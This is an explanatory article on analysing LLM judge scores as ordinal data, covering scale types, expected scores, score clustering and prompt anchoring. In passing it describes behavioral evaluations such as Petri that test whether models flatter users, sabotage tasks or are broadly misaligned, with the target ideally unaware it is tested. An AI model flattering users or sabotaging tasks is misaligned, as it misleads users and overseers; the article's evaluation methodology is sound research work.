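# Treating LLM Ratings as Ordinal Data in Behavioral and Judge Evaluations

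## What kind of number an LLM rating is

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in reply to text. Its developers want to know how good its replies are and how it tends to act across far more conversations than people can read, so they have a second model do much of the reading. An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares texts, usually the outputs of other models. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) introduced LLM judging for multi-turn conversations, using OpenAI's GPT-4 with instructions to act as "an impartial judge". *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) described LLM judging as the de facto standard for subjective evaluation at scale.

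*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes pointwise scoring, in which the judge gives a number to a single response, from pairwise comparison, in which it picks the better of two. According to *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), models' judgments match people's more closely when the models compare pairs than when they give scores. Evaluators still use scores, partly because a comparison cannot show that both responses are bad, as Katoch and colleagues point out.

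Scores are also the usual output of a behavioral evaluation, which tests how a model tends to act, such as whether it flatters users or sabotages a task. One widely used tool is Petri, which began at the AI company Anthropic and is now developed by the nonprofit Meridian Labs. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, an auditor model invents a scenario and plays the user, and a target model responds, ideally without detecting that it is in a test. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on up to 38 built-in dimensions, such as unprompted sycophancy. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessments of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026). *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) introduced a sister tool that generates many scenarios around a single behavior.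 Its headline figure is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more, and it can also report the average score. Petri also averages scores by default when a user runs the same scenario several times, according to Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results*.

A judge needs some account of what its numbers mean, and the account may be very short. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), the prompt for rating news summaries contains a definition of the quality in question, such as coherence or fluency, and labels only the two ends of a five-point scale: 1 is very poor and 5 is excellent. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) takes another route for sycophancy and anchors the middle. A 3 means that the model, though the user's question was neutral, elevates the user's earlier claim to an equally valid alternative, and 4 and 5 cover stronger forms. A fuller rubric defines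 every level. The following one, for helpfulness, is an invented example:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Does not help the user, or misleads them |
| 2 | Addresses the question, but with errors that make it unusable |
| 3 | Partly useful; the user must correct or complete it |
| 4 | Correct and useful, with minor flaws |
| 5 | Correct, complete and clear |

Each step up this rubric is an improvement, but the wording doesn't establish that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, and it isn't obvious what would.

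### Four kinds of scale

The standard vocabulary for this problem comes from a dispute over whether sensations such as loudness can be measured. The British Association appointed a committee to consider the question in 1932, but after years of debate its members still disagreed about what measurement was. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) proposed calling any assignment of numerals by a rule "measurement" and classifying the resulting scales by how much one can change the numerals without losing information.

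| Scale | What the numbers record | Changes that lose nothing | Example | Summaries it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Any one-to-one swap of labels | Numbers on football shirts | Counts, most common value |
| Ordinal | Order as well | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals | Median, percentiles |
| Interval | Equal differences as well | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit | Mean, standard deviation |
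| Ratio | Equal ratios as well, with a true zero | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length, weight | Coefficient of variation |

The important distinction for LLM ratings is between ordinal and interval data. Temperature in degrees Celsius is interval data. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as a rise from 20 to 30, because equal intervals of temperature correspond to equal expansions of a fluid. A rubric puts scores in order but provides no comparable operation to show that the steps between them are equal, so a pointwise score is ordinal data unless someone gives a further reason to think they are. Analysts seldom give one, and Katoch and colleagues observe that leaderboards routinely treat such scores as interval data by applying metric models such as a comparison of means, a t-test or a linear regression.

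Meridian Labs recommends that Petri's users look at differences in score between runs rather than absolute scores, because judges are more consistent within one rubric than they are calibrated across several. Subtraction removes a constant offset, but comparing the differences still assumes that the scale's steps are equal, so that one point means the same thing at the bottom of the scale as at the top.

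### The relabeling test

Stevens's classification implies that a conclusion from ordinal data should hold under any relabeling of the scores that keeps their order. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026) gives an example from satisfaction surveys. An analyst could replace the labels 1 to 5 with A to E, or with 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41, without adding or losing information.

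Ordinal ratings should be analyzed as ordinal because otherwise the finding depends partly on which numerals the analyst chooses. Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, imagine a mathematics test that only ranks children by ability. Squaring the scores does not change the ranking. Yet a t-test might find that boys outperform girls on the original scores and find no significant difference on the squared ones, even though neither set of scores is the right one.

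A median passes the test in the sense that the response in the middle stays in the middle, whatever the labels. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, used medians to audit whether companies' models slant or censor answers to suit their makers. They argue that a mean is inappropriate because the psychological distances between verbal labels are unequal. But their measure of deviation begins by subtracting the other models' median score on a question from the target model's score, and a two-point deviation from 1 to 3 equals one from 3 to 5 only on an equally spaced scale.

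### One item or many

In survey research, a Likert item is a single question that people answer on a short ordered scale, such as 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A Likert scale is a set of related items, and Rensis Likert prescribed summing or averaging the answers before analysis. Researchers still disagree about whether to analyze those totals with metric models. Critics hold that adding ordinal answers cannot produce interval data, while defenders think the totals are close enough to interval data and the models are robust enough. However, Syiem and Velloso report that researchers largely agree that a single item should not be analyzed with a metric model.

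Most LLM ratings are single items in this sense, because the judge answers one question about one response with one number. Averaging a judge's answers to the same question over 1,000 responses does not produce a Likert scale, which combines answers to many different questions about one thing. Running the same judge five times on the same transcript does not produce one either. Adding up a judge's ratings of a single response on a dozen separate aspects of helpfulness would come closer.

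### The scale behind the scores

Each ordinal score can be modeled as reflecting a continuous quantity that nobody observes directly, the quality of the response as the judge registers it. Statisticians call this quantity the latent scale, and they call the points where one score changes to the next cutpoints. The steps between scores may differ in size because the cutpoints may be unevenly spaced.

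Suppose quality runs from 0 to 100 and a judge's cutpoints are 10, 30, 50 and 90. Five responses with qualities 12, 29, 31, 55 and 88 then get scores of 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4. The 2-point rise in quality from the second response to the third raises the score by one, but the 33-point rise from the fourth to the fifth doesn't change it. A stricter judge, with cutpoints at 20, 45, 70 and 95, would give the same responses 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4.

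Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) model LLM judges in this way in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, with an element of chance, so a response close to a cutpoint may land on either side of it. This approach also accounts for their observation that LLMs given the same five-point scale use its range differently. One may produce all five values and another effectively only three. The latent scale remains an assumption, and its units come from the model that the analyst fits. Unlike averaging, this approach lets the analyst estimate the cutpoints from the ratings instead of fixing them in advance at equal distances.

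### Two models to compare

The following invented data is a running example. A judge with a five-point rubric like the one above rates 1,000 responses from each of two models. The models respond to separate sets of prompts, so no rating of one model pairs with a rating of the other.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 | 400 | 3.70 |
| Model B | 20 | 80 | 250 | 450 | 200 | 3.73 |

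Model A gets twice as many fives as model B and five times as many ones, but their means and medians barely reflect this difference. B's mean is 0.03 higher, a gap that chance alone could easily produce in samples of this size, and both medians are 4.

The relabeling test shows that the order of the means can depend on the spacing between labels. With the labels 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41, the mean is 21.30 for A and 17.33 for B. With 1, 11, 13, 14 and 15, which put the largest step at the bottom, the means are 12.60 and 13.45, so B leads again.

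A little algebra shows where the reversal comes from. The mean rises with each step that a response clears, so the difference between the two means is the size of each step, multiplied by the difference in the share of responses that clear it, summed over the four steps. Of B's responses 98% score above 1, against 90% of A's. For scores of 3 or more the shares are 90% and 80%, for 4 or more 65% and 60%, and for 5 they are 20% and 40%. Writing g₁ to g₄ for the sizes of the steps from the bottom up:

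mean of B − mean of A = 0.08g₁ + 0.10g₂ + 0.05g₃ − 0.20g₄

With every step equal to 1, B leads by 0.03. If the first three steps stay at 1 and the last exceeds 1.15, A overtakes B. B's lead therefore assumes that the step from "correct and useful, with minor flaws" to "correct, complete and clear" is worth less than 1.15 times each of the others, and the rubric gives no reason to accept or reject this assumption.

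Ranking two groups of ratings can require a value judgment even without using the mean. The blog essay *Ordinal data, metadata, and models* points out that an order on single values does not determine an order on distributions. When one group has more of both the best and the worst scores, any ranking of the two groups includes a decision about how many fives make up for a one, even if the analyst doesn't notice making it. A medical advice service might decide this very differently from a novelist who wants one excellent draft out of ten. For now, the choice between A and B remains open.

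### Should the scale type decide the analysis?

Statisticians have argued since Stevens about whether to use means and standard deviations with ordinal scales, and he was less strict than his reputation suggests. He held that these statistics "ought not to be used" with such scales, since they imply knowledge of more than rank order. But he gave the practice a "pragmatic sanction" because it often leads to fruitful results, and said the statistics are in error to the extent that the steps between scale points are unequal.

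The best-known reply is a two-page story by the psychometrician Frederic Lord, *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (1953). A retired professor sells shirt numbers to football teams from a vending machine, and the freshmen complain that theirs are too low. The professor protests that shirt numbers are only labels and must not be added, but a statistician adds them anyway. The numbers in the machine have a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16.0. The freshmen's 1,600 numbers have a mean of 50.3, which is ten standard errors lower. By an inequality that holds for any distribution, the probability of a gap that large by chance is below 1 in 100, so someone has very likely tampered with the machine. The statistician argues that the calculation works the same way wherever the numbers came from.

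Those who side with Lord argue that a statistical test concerns the numbers themselves, and that its usefulness depends on the question the analyst wants to answer. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, add that real data often fit none of Stevens's types, and that treating every imperfect interval scale as ordinal discards information. Defenders of Stevens answer that a result which depends on an arbitrary choice of numerals is not a result about the world. Zand Scholten and Borsboom deny that Lord's story is a counterexample. The statistician's conclusion concerns the machine's bias, not the players' identities, and they argue that this bias, as expressed by the mean number issued, lies on an interval scale.

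Their reply also applies to Models A and B. A t-test can properly address whether the judge gives one model higher scores on average, because that question is about the judge's output, and Lord's statistician would be right to run the test. But whether one model's answers are better is a question about quality, and using the average scores to answer it depends on how much quality separates each score from the next.

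Researchers still analyze ordinal data in different ways. In 94 papers from the 2024 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, Syiem and Velloso counted 257 tests comparing ordinal measures across several conditions or groups. Of these, 71 were analyses of variance, which compare means, 126 were standard rank tests, and 60 were a hybrid of the two.

A recent measure of flattery shows how the pragmatic sanction can be checked. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) have a model grade the intensity of praise in each sentence of a response on an ordinal scale. They convert the grades to numbers between 0 and 1, add them up, and subtract the amount of praise that the context warrants. Stevens's strict rule forbids the addition. But they fitted the measure's parameters to human labels and tested it on held-out responses, where it ranked a response with excessive praise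 above an acceptable one 92% of the time, compared with 70% for a GPT-5.4 judge. This comparison with human labels justifies the arithmetic, and averages of raw judge scores are usually reported without one.

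## How a judge produces a score, and why scores cluster

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a short number. Before each one it computes a value called a logit for every token it could write next, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. If z₁ to z₅ are the logits of the tokens "1" to "5", the probability of score k among the five is

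P(k) = exp(z_k / T) / [exp(z₁ / T) + … + exp(z₅ / T)]

where T is the temperature, a setting that the user chooses. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities stay as the model computed them. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the likeliest score, and at 0 the software simply takes the likeliest one. A judge that has read a rubric and a response therefore produces five probabilities, and evaluators need a rule to turn them into one number.

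Many judges write out their reasoning before they score, and the reasoning can contain other digits, such as the 2 in "step 2". To find the probabilities for the score itself, the procedure in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), which covers judges of images and text, locates the label "Score:" and takes the first digit from 1 to 5 after it. Commercial services may return only part of the distribution. Gemini 2.5 Flash gives the 20 most likely tokens, so the procedure assigns any missing score a probability of 1 in 100,000.

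### Mode, median and mean

Suppose a judge reads two responses, X and Y, and produces these probabilities at a temperature of 1:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mode | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response X | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 5 | 4 | 3.85 |
| Response Y | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 5 | 4 | 3.95 |

The mode is the most likely score, which a judge reports at temperature 0. The median is the lowest score at which the running total of the probabilities reaches one half. The mean, usually called the expected score, is the sum of each score multiplied by its probability. For X, the mean is 1 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.10 + 3 × 0.20 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0.40 = 3.85.

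Evaluators can also let the software draw a score at random according to the probabilities. X gets a 5 in 40% of runs and a 1 in 5% of them, and two runs give the same score only 27.5% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of a 5 rises to 58%, and the expected score computed from the new probabilities rises from 3.85 to 4.34. An expected score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the temperature.

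A judge's scores can vary between runs even at temperature 0. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn et al., 2026), three LLM judges each graded the same 15 Thai bar-exam answers three times at temperature 0, on a scale from 0 to 10. The standard deviation of a judge's three scores for the same answer averaged 0.00 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.25 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.39 for GPT-5.4 Pro.

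G-Eval, a 2023 method for rating summaries and dialogue, was an early use of the expected score. It weights each possible score by its token probability. At the time, OpenAI did not give users the probabilities for its best models. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) approximated the expected score by averaging ten scores sampled at a temperature of 1. This approximation is rough. For response X, an average of ten samples has a standard error of 0.38, almost four times the gap between X and Y.

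Behavioral evaluations use expected scores too. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) studies models that misbehave broadly after training on a narrow set of bad examples. GPT-4o rates their responses from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values. If it gives "30" a probability of 60% and "40" a probability of 40%, the response scores 34. The expected score takes the judge's uncertainty into account, but it can hide how uncertain the judge was. On a five-point scale, a judge evenly split between 1 and 5 and a judge certain of 3 both produce an expected score of 3.

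X and Y have the same mode and median but different expected scores. Computing an expected score treats the scores as interval data, which again assumes equal steps. With the labels 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 from the previous section, X has an expected score of 22.05 and Y has 21.47, which reverses their order. As with models A and B, the order depends on the size of the last step. It would stay the same under every relabeling only if one response were at least as likely as the other to receive each score or a higher one.

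We can also use all five probabilities without the assumption by comparing one score drawn from the judge for each response. Y's score would be higher 36.6% of the time and X's 35.6% of the time, so the judge barely distinguishes the responses on order alone.

### Does the mean beat the mode?

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two rules on pairs of responses where the better one was known. A judge earned one point for favoring the better response and half a point for a tie. The 120 comparisons covered every combination of four judges (from OpenAI's GPT-4o down to models with 7 billion parameters), three ways of asking for a judgment, five test sets, and prompts with and without written reasoning. The mean was more accurate in 92 of them.

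For pointwise scores, using the mean instead of the mode could raise accuracy by several percentage points. On RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 such pairs, GPT-4o rated responses from 1 to 9 without written reasoning. Its accuracy was 84.0% with the mode and 88.0% with the mean. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, rose from 72.2% to 79.3%.

Nearly all of this improvement comes from breaking ties. GPT-4o's modes tied on 17% of the pairs, and on those pairs the mean favored the right response 72% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. This accounts for about 3.7 of the 4 points. Llama's modes tied on 35% of pairs, and the mean favored the right response on 69% of them, which accounts for about 6.7 of its 7.1 points. So when a judge gives two responses the same score, its probabilities often still contain usable information about which is better.

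Wang and colleagues also tested the ordinal rule from the end of the X and Y example, which compares two responses by how often one would outscore the other. Its accuracy was 87.8% for GPT-4o and 78.9% for Llama, both within half a percentage point of the accuracy from using the mean. The benefit comes from using the whole distribution, and the equal-step assumption adds very little. It therefore doesn't show that the steps between scores are equal.

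Writing out reasoning before scoring reduces the benefit of using the mean of a judge's score distribution. When GPT-4o wrote an explanation first, the standard deviation of its score probabilities on RewardBench fell from 10.3% of the scale's length to 3.9%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a judge commits to one line of reasoning and loses its initial uncertainty. With the mean as the score, judges were more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons. However, the tests only covered models from 2024 or earlier, and newer models that reason at length may benefit more from reasoning.

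Later results are less one-sided. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) used Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, as the judge. The judge's expected scores did better than its likeliest scores on RewardBench 2 (0.744 against 0.698), and the gain was bigger on a subtask about telling similar answers apart. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the expected scores agreed with people slightly more often (62.7% against 60.4%) but had a slightly lower rank correlation (0.67 against 0.70).

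Using the expected score can also make a judge less accurate. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared expected scores with ordinary ten-point ratings on ten sets of response pairs. Expected scores raised average accuracy from 76% to 80% for Llama 3.3 70B but lowered it from 74% to 64% for Qwen3 14B. When the judges ranked the responses of 22 models, Qwen3 14B's ordinary ratings had a rank correlation of 0.40 with a reference ranking by GPT-5-mini, while its expected scores had a correlation of −0.15. A judge's probabilities therefore need checking before they are used.

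### Bunching at the top

Judges often concentrate their ratings on a few of the allowed values, whatever rule produces the number. This is called score clustering. In ratings of chatbot responses, scores most often cluster at the high end of the scale.

Girrbach and colleagues took 5,000 prompts from a public dataset, each with a preferred and a rejected response. Twelve judges rated every response ten times at a temperature of 0.7, on both a five-point and a ten-point scale, without a reference answer. Even the most consistent judges gave their most frequent score for a response only 70–80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40–50% of the time. On the ten-point scale, the preferred responses often averaged above 8, but some judges gave the rejected responses an average between 7 and 8, so variation between runs could easily obscure the difference.

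Ties were very common on the five-point scale. Measured against GPT-4's preferences, Llama 70B scored the preferred response higher in 50.1% of pairs, tied in 42.5% and got the order wrong in 7.4%. InternLM2.5 20B tied in 69% of pairs. With ten points, Llama's ties fell to 27.1%, while its correct orderings rose to 61.2% and its wrong ones to 11.7%, so the finer scale added real information along with some noise.

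More recent judges also give tied scores. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) studies judges that pick the best of several responses to a prompt, and reports a tie rate of 24.8% for GPT-5.2 on a sample of 500 prompts. An order-preserving relabeling cannot break these ties, because it maps equal scores to equal scores.

Scores may cluster near the top of a scale because most of the responses are good. One way to check is to give the same responses to different judges. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models spread their scores for candidate solutions to research-level mathematics problems across a scale from 1 to 10. Two Qwen3 models scored the same solutions mostly near 10, so at least part of that clustering comes from the judges.

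### Compression toward the middle

Another check uses material whose quality is known to cover the whole scale. In the Clock Drawing Test, a screening test for cognitive impairment, people draw a clock showing ten past eleven. Clinicians score the drawing from 0, not recognizable as a clock, to 5, an accurate clock. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) used 597 drawings with human scores, 100 at each level except 0, where only 97 were available. A judge that agreed with the human raters would spread its scores almost evenly.

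Judges from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families all gave too few 0s and 5s and too many scores in between, especially 1s and 4s. GPT-5, the most accurate of these judges, missed the human score by 0.67 points on average and came within one point of it on 92% of the drawings. A vision model trained on thousands of scored drawings missed by 0.52 points on average and came within one point on 91%.

Accuracy within one point hides this kind of error. A judge that scored every 0 as a 1 and every 5 as a 4, and made no other mistakes, would be 100% accurate by this measure. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0. Of the 100 that deserved a 5, it gave a 4 to 60 and a 5 to only 22.

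Some error toward the middle is unavoidable, because an item that belongs at the end of a scale can only be misrated in that direction. The trained vision model erred toward the middle on 25.6% of the drawings, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5. The difference is statistically significant but not enormous.

Zhang and colleagues interpret the pattern as reluctance to use extreme scores, and they point out that GPT-5 gave a 5 to 26 drawings that humans scored 4, which shows that it can use the top score. But a judge that was merely reluctant would still give more 5s to drawings that humans scored 5 than to those they scored 4, and GPT-5 gave slightly fewer. Its choice between 4 and 5 was almost unrelated to the human score, which looks more like difficulty telling the drawings apart than reluctance to use the top score.

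They then tried to remove the compression by showing 30 scored drawings to GPT-5, five for each level. The average error fell to 0.56, and the share of true 5s that got a 5 rose from 22% to 52%, so the examples helped it recognize a good clock. But the share of true 0s that got a 0 rose only from 35% to 41%, and these drawings matter most for detecting severe impairment. The remaining errors still moved scores toward the middle of the scale.

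### Two or three values

The bar-exam study contains an extreme case of clustering. Its rubric defines eight tiers by the correctness of the final answer and the quality of the reasoning, and each tier has a range of scores. A judge picks a tier and then a score within its range, in half points from 0 to 10. Akarajaradwong and colleagues had 26 LLM judges and three human examiners grade the same 15 answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave nine answers a 3.5 and the other six a 7.5.

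Haiku's written justifications were coherent legal analyses of a suitable length, so the grading wasn't obviously careless, but the scores reduced those analyses to something close to pass or fail. When Haiku graded the full set of 150 answers, it also gave a few scores of 1.5 and 5.5. Its mean on that set was 5.03, a score it did not give to any answer.

A judge can have thousands of possible reasons for a score and still give only two different scores, so the size of the official scale is a poor guide to how finely the judge distinguishes responses. A table of how often each value occurs takes a minute to make and shows when a judge is using only a few values.

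### What clustering does to the numbers

The cutpoints from the previous section make these patterns easier to compare. Suppose the quality of a set of responses is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and four judges rate them on a five-point scale without random error. The judges differ only in where they place the cutpoints.

| Judge | Cutpoints | Chance that two responses tie | Standard deviation of scores | Average difference in quality behind a one-point gap |
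|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all scores equally | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 20% | 1.41 | 20 everywhere |
| Bunches at the top | 2, 5, 10, 40 | 45% | 0.87 | 2.5 between 1 and 2; 45 between 4 and 5 |
| Compresses toward the middle | 5, 30, 70, 95 | 29% | 0.95 | 15 at either end; 32.5 on either side of 3 |
| Uses only 2 and 5 | 50 | 50% | 1.50 | No one-point gaps; the three-point gap is worth 50 |

For the judge whose scores bunch at the top, a drop from 5 to 4 reflects 18 times as large a loss of quality as a drop from 2 to 1, but an average counts both as one point. This judge also gives a 5 to every response with a quality of 40 or higher, so its scores cannot distinguish a decent response from an excellent one. Two models that differ only in that range would get the same average.

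Compression affects ties less, but it makes the outer scores rare and the middle ones broad. A 3 covers everything from 30 to 70, so if a model improves from 35 to 65 on every response, the judge's scores don't change.

Bunching and compression both reduce the standard deviation, so a small difference in means can look large when an analyst reports it in standard deviations. But a large standard deviation doesn't guarantee that a judge makes fine distinctions. The scores of the judge with two values vary more than those of the judge that uses the whole scale, though each one shows only whether the response is above or below 50. Haiku's 15 bar-exam scores have a standard deviation of 2.0, compared with 1.6 for Claude 4.6 Opus and about 1.5 for two of the three human examiners.

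### Tested explanations and conjectures

The longest-documented explanation for clustering is that models favor certain numbers. In 2024, Stureborg and colleagues collected 64,000 ratings of news summaries from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a scale from 1 to 100. Most fell between 70 and 100, with peaks at round numbers, especially 90 and 95, while scores such as 92 were rare. In *CBEval* (2024), models graded 1,000 student essays from 1 to 100 and also favored multiples of 5, but their most common grade was 65. The most common score evidently varies with the models or the task.

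*Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test because it changed the allowed numbers while keeping the responses and criteria fixed. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5-mini gave the top score in 78.9% of 2,284 evaluations. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, its most frequent score was 7.0, in 58.5% of evaluations. Excellent responses could explain the first result, but not a preference for 7.0 over the maximum of 7.2. Kim and colleagues say the mechanism behind such effects is still unclear.

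If scores cluster because judges prefer certain numerals, we should be able to measure that preference separately and subtract it. In *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026) asked five small open models for random numbers within the scoring range. A model without preferences would give each number equal probability, but two of the five favored the highest numbers, two tended toward 1, and one favored both ends. When each judge scored real texts, Asato and colleagues then lowered the probability of its favorite numbers and raised the probability of the others.

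The version of this correction that also describes the rating task raised the average rank correlation with human scores from 0.34 to 0.38 for summary coherence, from 0.56 to 0.62 for how closely two sentences are related, and from 0.62 to 0.72 for how similar they are. Most of the gain for similarity came from one model, Llama-3.1-8B, which rose from 0.07 to 0.47. The other four rose from 0.75 to 0.78 on average.

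For the helpfulness of chatbot responses, the correction raised the figure only from 0.13 to 0.14. Four of the five judges gave most responses a 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, although the most common human score was 4. These judges did not favor 3 when picking numbers at random, so the correction made 3 even more likely. Numeral preference causes clustering in some judges and tasks, but it does not explain the clustering here.

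The clock-drawing study tested two other explanations for the compression. A lack of examples accounts for part of it, mostly at the top of the scale. The second explanation, that medical language makes models cautious about extreme scores, is unlikely. When Zhang and colleagues removed every clinical term from the prompt, GPT-5's average error rose from 0.67 to 0.82, and it gave a 5 to only 5% of the drawings that deserved one.

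The remaining explanations are conjectures. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models learn to avoid extreme ratings from training on human preferences, because human raters avoid them too. Testing this would require comparing the same model before and after that training, which they did not do. Girrbach and colleagues attribute high scores to the lack of a reference answer, since most responses look strong in isolation, but they did not compare ratings with and without one. Stureborg and colleagues note that academic grading also rarely uses scores from 1 to 60, which might be where GPT-4 learned to avoid them.

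The rubric may explain Haiku's two values. The scores 1.5, 3.5, 5.5 and 7.5 are the midpoints of four of the rubric's tiers, which run from 1 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 6 and 7 to 8. Haiku may have chosen a tier on the merits of the answer and then taken the middle of the range. An easy test would be to change the ranges and see whether the scores move with them.

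## How the range, labels and examples anchor a scale

Anchoring a scale means fixing what each score stands for, and a judge's prompt can do this in four ways. The numerical range sets the lowest and highest scores and the values allowed between them. Verbal labels attach a word or phrase to some or all scores. A rubric describes what a text at each score is like, and scored examples show the judge actual texts with the scores they should get.

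A weakly anchored question might read "Rate how toxic this sentence is from 1 to 5", which gives only a range. A strongly anchored form of the same question would add the other three columns of this invented table:

| Score | Label | Rubric | Scored example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not toxic | Neutral or friendly | "The bus leaves at nine." |
| 2 | Slightly toxic | Dismissive, but without an insult | "I suppose that's the best you can do." |
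| 3 | Moderately toxic | A mild insult or stereotype | "People from the coast are lazy." |
| 4 | Very toxic | A severe insult | "People from the coast are vermin." |
| 5 | Extremely toxic | A call to harm or expel people | "Drive everyone from the coast out of town." |

Two judges using the weak form could agree completely about which sentences are worse and still disagree about whether a stereotype deserves a 2 or a 4. The strong form should bring their scores closer together.

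### Ten models, three prompts and four scales

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) measured how much these choices affect scores. LLM judges rated 501 short sentences for sentiment, from very negative to very positive, and 521 for toxicity. People rated the same sentences on a scale from 1 to 7, with a label and a description for every score. Each sentence in the sentiment set had 10 human ratings, and each in the toxicity set had 15.

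The judges were ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, each tested with three prompts. The shortest prompt gave little more than the range and a few labels. The middle one added instructions and three scored examples, and the longest added scoring guidance for the values on the scale, a step-by-step procedure and more examples. Each prompt had four versions, which used whole numbers from 1 to 7, from −3 to 3 or from 0 to 100, or decimals from 0 to 1. Combining the ten models, three prompts and four scales gave 120 judge designs for each task. Vaugrante and Hagendorff converted every score to the 1–7 scale.

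A design's mean score differed from the mean human score by 0.11 points on average (0.07 for sentiment and 0.16 for toxicity), and 7% of the 240 designs were off by more than 0.3. These figures measure whether a judge is too harsh or too lenient overall, and errors in opposite directions cancel out. The average error on a single sentence was larger, at 0.37 points for sentiment and 0.61 for toxicity. Two widely used toxicity classifiers did much worse than the judges, with mean scores 0.82 and 1.03 points too low.

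With the same model and prompt, changing the scale could shift a judge's mean toxicity score by up to 0.93 points, and the average shift was 0.19. For sentiment, the largest shift was 0.24 and the average was 0.06.

Judges using the scale from −3 to 3 over-rated toxicity by 0.31 points on average, compared with an average deviation of 0.10 to 0.13 on the other three scales. Without that scale, the largest shift from changing scales falls from 0.93 to 0.29.

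Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that judges treat 0 as "neutral" instead of as the midpoint. A harmless sentence should get −3, the bottom of the scale. A judge that treats the sentence as neutral may give it a 0, which converts to a 4, the score labeled "moderately toxic" for the human raters. One such mistake in every ten sentences would raise the mean by 0.3, about the size of the observed error. They didn't test this explanation directly, but two of their results support it. The over-rating shrank with longer prompts, which make the meaning of the scores clearer. For sentiment, where the midpoint really is neutral, the −3 to 3 scale did no worse than the 1 to 7 scale.

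The finer scales, 0–1 and 0–100, came slightly closer to the human ratings. Their average deviation was 0.08 points, compared with 0.15 for the two seven-point scales, and their average error on a single sentence was 0.44, compared with 0.55. The −3 to 3 scale also accounts for much of this difference, since the 1 to 7 scale had a deviation of 0.10 and an error of 0.51. Rounding may explain some of the rest. Each sentence's human score is an average, so a judge restricted to whole numbers must miss a score of 3.4, for example, by at least 0.4.

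Longer prompts improved toxicity ratings but made almost no difference for sentiment. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement (1 is perfect), stayed at 0.96 for sentiment. For toxicity it rose from 0.910 with the shortest prompt to 0.941 with the longest, and the average error per sentence fell from 0.68 to 0.50. People agreed with each other less about toxicity (0.68) than about sentiment (0.86), so there was more for the prompt to clarify. The three prompts differ in several ways at once, so the results don't isolate the effect of the guidance, the examples or the procedure.

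The choice of model mattered too, and no model was best in every case. For toxicity, GLM-5.3 agreed with people best in four of the twelve combinations of prompt and scale but ranked ninth in two others. Averaging the ratings from three designs that used different models reduced the deviation from the human mean by 37% for sentiment and 35% for toxicity. Averaging one model's toxicity ratings over three scales reduced it by only 4.6% when the −3 to 3 scale was excluded from the comparison.

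### What the conversion assumes

To compare a 70 out of 100 with a 5 out of 7, Vaugrante and Hagendorff rescaled the scores linearly. A score x on a scale from a to b becomes

1 + 6 × (x − a) / (b − a)

so a 70 on the 0–100 scale becomes 5.2, and a 1 on the −3 to 3 scale becomes 5.

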